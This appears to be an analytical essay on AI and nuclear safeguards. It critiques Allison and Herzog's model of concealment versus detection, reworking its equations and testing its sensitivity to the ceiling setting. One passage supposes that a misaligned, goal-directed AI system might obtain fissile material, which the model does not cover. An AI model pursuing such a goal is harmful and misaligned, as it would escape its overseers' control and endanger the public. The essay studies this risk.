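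The same economy would make searching cheaper. If an AI analyst could do a week's checking for a few dollars, 32,000 false alarms would be affordable to check. Satellites and sensors would cost less too. Robots could help on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2024) describes research at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico on how AI and robotics could support inspectors at nuclear sites. The IAEA's funding priorities in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* include AI analysis, more remote monitoring and more laboratory capacity for environmental samples, such as dust that may carry traces of nuclear material.

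Cheaper sampling may be more useful than cheaper imagery. Many innocent factories are warm, guarded and windowless, but hardly any contain traces of highly enriched uranium. A sample could therefore rule out most false alarms, or confirm a real one, when more images could not. However, the best samples come from inside or near the building, and collecting them requires permission.

### Permission to look

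Better software does not give inspectors any new right to enter a building. In a state without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Evidence from AI may be easier to reject than other evidence. Montgomery notes that AI systems are fragile and hard to interpret, which lowers confidence in their results, and argues that nonproliferation work needs purpose-built tools. A government that doesn't want inspectors could reasonably ask why a site was on the list, and a high score from a model would be a weak justification. With 1,000 false alarms for every real plant, most governments that objected would also be right. The IAEA would have to narrow the list with other evidence before asking for access, or it would soon lose credibility.

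Private owners would object too. In an automated economy, a factory's software and layout might be its most valuable secrets, and its owner might fear inspection robots that record everything. Allison and Herzog expect commercial secrecy, concerns about sovereignty, slow validation and bureaucracy to leave promising detection algorithms unused for years. Such delays would be more dangerous if factories could be built within months. States could agree on what inspection machines may record and who may see the data, but they would have to negotiate this agreement before they needed it.

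### The will to act

Detecting a nuclear facility doesn't by itself stop a country from building or expanding it. The United States knew about Israel's Dimona reactor by 1960, and Israel still became a nuclear power. Analysts have watched Yongbyon for decades while North Korea has expanded it. A UN panel monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal. Beyond Parallel says the end of UN oversight has made Yongbyon's expansion more worrying.

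Governments have usually strengthened detection only after discovering a failure, as they did after Iraq, and there is little sign that they will act sooner on AI. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2026) describes discussions of AI at recent treaty meetings as vague, and expects resistance on sensitive subjects such as AI in nuclear command. It suggests that members begin with technical uses, including AI for IAEA safeguards, where limited cooperation may be possible. This is sensible because many governments that disagree about disarmament could still agree to pay for better video review. It would help less in a case like North Korea's, where the main obstacle is disagreement among the powers able to pressure the government about whether to do so.

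## A formal model that sets production technology against detection

Whether AI makes secret nuclear plants harder to find depends partly on whether concealment or detection improves faster. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this that estimates how many secret weapons programmes would go undetected over ten years if AI progressed at different speeds. Their article won a best paper award for 2025 from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to the James Martin Center, where Herzog teaches (CNS, 2025). The estimates depend on settings that Allison and Herzog chose, mostly without direct measurements. One of these settings, an upper limit on how far technology can help a secret programme, affects the estimates more than the speed of AI progress does.

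### Two indices and the gap between them

One index, P, stands for how well technology lets a state work towards a bomb without discovery. Better AI advice, 3D printing and machine tools all raise it, so it combines the ability to produce fissile material with the ability to hide the work. The other index, D, stands for how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find such work. P starts at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, because Allison and Herzog judge that detection has a clear lead. The numbers have no unit. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

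RAI = P − D

It starts at −30. A negative value favours detection, and a positive one favours the secret programme.

P follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since the start and g is the growth rate. P starts at 20 and approaches a ceiling of 120 as the exponential term shrinks towards zero. The ceiling represents the limits that materials and physical throughput would impose "even with superintelligent design aids". Three scenarios differ only in g.

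| Scenario | Early doubling time | g per year | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.23 | The spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.33 | Moore's law for computer chips, and the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.19 | Continued near-exponential progress in AI |

Governments tend to improve detection in bursts, often after a crisis, so D rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to past improvements such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material and the routine use of high-resolution satellite images. They also model a much larger "moonshot" detection programme, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

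### From the gap to undetected attempts

The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap at that moment:

Pr = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is close to 100% when detection technology is far ahead of secret production technology, and 55% when the two are level. It falls towards 10% as secret production pulls ahead, but no lower, since monitoring always has some chance of finding something.

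The article first prints this formula as equation 2, without the 10% floor and with a minus sign that would make detection more likely as secret programmes gained the advantage, which contradicts the surrounding text. Equation 5, the version above, corrects the sign and matches the published results, but an appendix repeats the sign error.

Allison and Herzog assume that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year between them, or one every twenty years. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the result over the decade, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

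R = ∫ 0.05 × (1 − Pr) dt, from year 0 to year 10

The chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R). An R of 0.40, for example, means a 33% chance.

Another version of the model adds opportunism, meaning that states try more often once they believe they can escape detection. The attempt rate rises towards four times its normal level, and most of the increase happens when P is around 40 points ahead. The table gives R for each combination, with the chance of at least one undetected attempt in brackets.

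| Scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Large detection programme | Ordinary upgrades, opportunism | Large programme, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

The large programme almost eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow and halves it in the middle case, but hardly reduces it if AI is transformative. Allison and Herzog call this a "strategic fork". They argue that if AI advances fast enough, better detection will no longer be sufficient, and governments will have to restrain the technology or reduce the demand for nuclear weapons.

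The opportunism results are less secure than the others. Allison and Herzog say they chose the settings behind them for plausibility and had no precedent to go on. The stated settings also give about 1.3 for transformative AI and 0.4 for disruptive AI, not quite the published 1.44 and 0.36. The simulation may have used a steeper response than the published one. The discrepancy doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

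### The same results by hand

The detection formula is so steep that it works almost like a switch. If P is ten points behind D, inspectors find 98% of attempts, and if it is ten points ahead they find 12%. Nearly all the undetected attempts therefore come after P overtakes D, and R is roughly

0.05 × 0.9 × (years left in the decade after the curves cross)

For limited AI, the curves cross when P reaches 55, the level of D between years three and seven:

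120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

which gives t = 6.3 years. The other cases work the same way.

| Case | Curves cross (years) | Years left | R by hand | Published R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited AI, large programme | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI, large programme | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
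| Transformative AI, large programme | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Without opportunism, the model is mostly a way to work out when P passes D, because the size of P's lead after that makes almost no difference.

The large programme's best result also depends on when the calculation stops. With limited AI, P would overtake D after 10.3 years, about four months after the decade ends. Allison and Herzog treat the two curves as never crossing. Over fifteen years with no further upgrades, R would be about 0.21 with the large programme and 0.39 without it. This is still a large benefit, but the programme would have delayed most of the risk rather than removed it.

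The shortcut also shows that faster AI progress than in the transformative scenario would raise R only slightly. R is 0.40 in that scenario and would reach its maximum of 0.45 if P overtook D on the first day. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That is more than twice as fast as in the transformative scenario, but using METR's rate for P would raise R only to 0.43.

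### The ceiling largely decides the answer

D never rises above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the large programme, while the ceiling on P is 120. Technology therefore always overtakes detection eventually, and AI only affects how soon. Allison and Herzog include the ceiling to represent limits on physical throughput, but by setting it above every level of detection, they assume that these limits will not keep secret programmes within reach of inspectors. The model therefore cannot test whether they will, which is one of the main things a reader might hope to learn from it.

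Rerunning the transformative scenario with lower ceilings, and everything else unchanged, gives very different results.

| Ceiling on P | R with ordinary upgrades | R with large programme |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 120 (published) | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With a ceiling of 40, P can never catch up with D, which starts at 50 and only goes up. Inspectors would still find nearly every attempt, whether AI doubled its abilities every seven months or every week. Any ceiling below 50 has broadly the same effect.

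The article's main conclusion, that detection can't contain transformative AI, depends just as much on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 70, technology would still overtake ordinary detection within two years, but the large programme would regain the lead in year three and cut R by about 90%.

Appendix A of the article tests how sensitive the results are to each setting. It uses ceilings of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, all well above the highest value of D. Allison and Herzog find that the ceiling has only a secondary effect, which is true within that range.

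A one-weapon centrifuge plant is small and uses little power, which is a reason to doubt that physical limits alone would keep it visible, although its purchases and suppliers might expose it. But the indices have no unit, so measuring a real plant could not establish whether the ceiling should be 40, 70 or 120. A fixed ceiling also leaves out the possibility that automated industry would raise the physical limits.

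Allison and Herzog's (2025) browser version of the model, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, lets readers change the ceiling and several other settings. It describes the model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast", and the article calls the ceiling a stylised stand-in for limits on materials.

### How well the other settings hold up

Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the detection formula to match the IAEA's 90% target, which is not a measured rate for finding secret plants. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, which they cite, lists 90% as the "high" setting and 20% as the "low" setting for deciding how much declared material inspectors check.

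The formula puts today's detection rate far above 90%. At the starting gap of −30, it implies that inspectors would miss only about one secret attempt in 180,000. Detection falls to 90% only when P is about five points behind D. Near-certain detection is hard to reconcile with Libya's programme, which by Kemp's account stayed hidden for 16 years, or with the IAEA's admission that it can't locate a plant Iran has declared. The model may therefore understate the present danger and overstate how suddenly it would grow.

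R also depends on the starting value of P, although Allison and Herzog say their results are robust to the initial gap as long as D is ahead. If P started at 30 instead of 20, limited AI would give an R of about 0.27, slightly more than disruptive AI gives in the published version. Nobody knows the present gap well enough to choose between 20 and 30.

The model also assumes, without testing it, that the two sides have roughly even odds when their indices are equal. If the odds instead became roughly even only when detectors were 25 points behind, R for limited AI would fall from 0.17 to less than 0.01. Allison and Herzog suggest that future research try to establish from history where the odds become even.

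They support the rate of 0.05 attempts a year with two main estimates. The first assumes that each of the ten or so capable states without a bomb has a 0.5% chance of trying each year, which adds up to 0.05. The second is based on the four secret efforts discovered since 1991. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two amount to about 0.06 attempts a year over 34 years, though any undiscovered programmes would raise that figure.

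The growth rate for transformative AI has the weakest source. It comes from an industry analyst's blog post, Constellation Research's *Monday's Musings* (2025), which presents "Ray's Law", the rule that AI capabilities double every seven months. The post gives the resulting two-year increase as 1,500%, but doubling at that pace gives about 980%. METR's estimate suggests that the doubling time for software work may be even shorter than seven months. In the transformative scenario, P would overtake D by about the end of 2026. However, 3D printing and robots have improved much more slowly than AI models, so the pace of AI progress doesn't show that secret enrichment is becoming easier at the same speed.

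The detection formula also leaves out how long an attempt takes. Each attempt faces one chance of detection, set by the gap when it begins, although a real programme takes years. If the 10% floor applied separately in each year, inspectors would find 41% of five-year programmes even after production technology had gained a decisive lead over detection. The model also doesn't include the possibility that an undetected attempt fails, as Libya's did.

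### What the model leaves out

Allison and Herzog set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. They acknowledge that alliances, regional rivalries and domestic pressure strongly affect whether a government seeks a bomb, and that one government's decision can influence another's. Their formula for the chance of at least one undetected attempt treats attempts as independent, which they say is a simplification. If one state's bomb prompted its neighbours to start their own programmes, attempts would cluster.

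The model also excludes AI systems that pursue their own goals. It treats even a superintelligent AI as a tool for human designers, and a note describes autonomous, goal-directed systems as a different class of risk. The attempt rate covers only states, so it leaves out companies as well as AI systems. The results therefore can't show whether a misaligned AI system could obtain fissile material.

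Combining production and concealment in one index also obscures differences among states. P would rise in the same way for a state that needs secrecy or lacks uranium as for one that enriches uranium openly and has little to hide.

### Would detection catch up by itself?

In the model, detection improves on fixed dates regardless of events. Montgomery expects governments to react to new dangers and so keep the overall balance roughly steady. Allison and Herzog agree that past crises led to better detection, but they doubt that the next reaction will come soon enough.

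If governments always regained the lead two years after losing it, and then kept it, R would be about 0.09 in all three AI scenarios, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 in the published version of the model. But with a ceiling of 120, regaining the lead permanently against transformative AI would require raising D by more than 70 points, and the large programme adds only 32. Montgomery's expectation is therefore much easier to accept if physical limits keep P low.

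Montgomery notes that secret programmes may learn from satellite images which kinds of facilities are easy to find, so progress in D could itself raise P.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, increased investment by both sides helped the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high. Hiding a nuclear plant is a different problem, so their result can't be applied directly, but it is a reason to doubt that whoever gains most from the early years of AI will keep gaining.

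### What Allison and Herzog recommend

The main proposal is a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative, which would bring together governments, technology companies, the IAEA and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. It could fund prizes and grants, build prototype sensors and deploy promising tools without the usual delays. Teams would also look for new routes to a bomb before anyone used them. Separately, the IAEA would regularly review whether to adopt methods such as AI analysis and wide-area environmental sampling, which volunteer countries could try out.

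Most of the model's problems don't undermine the case for spending more on detection. Extra spending helps when AI progress is slow or moderate, and with a lower ceiling it also helps against transformative AI. Allison and Herzog add that when progress is fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size does. The equations support this in the transformative scenario, but the benefit is tiny, since moving the first ordinary upgrade from year three to year one would delay the crossing by less than two months. With disruptive AI, the advice is wrong for that upgrade, because doubling its size would delay the crossing by six months and bringing it forward would not delay it at all.

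The paper also claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the transformative scenarios. By its own formula, the risk would fall by about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%. Halving the risk would require raising the minimum chance of detection to 55%. Wider environmental sampling may still be worth paying for, but this calculation is not a good argument for it.

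Allison and Herzog put more weight on controlling the technology if AI progress is very fast. They want export controls to cover AI models that anyone can download and adapt for weapons work. They also suggest marking AI output so that others can recognise it, and building audit records into manufacturing machines. The model doesn't test these measures, but it gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower growth. Halving the growth rate in the transformative scenario would delay the crossing by about a year and reduce R from 0.40 to 0.35. Controls would have to slow progress by nearly three-quarters to turn the transformative scenario into the disruptive one.

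Reducing the demand for nuclear weapons has a larger and more reliable effect. R is proportional to the number of attempts, so if security guarantees or better relations halved the rate of attempts, the expected number of undetected attempts would also halve, regardless of where the ceiling was or how fast AI improved.
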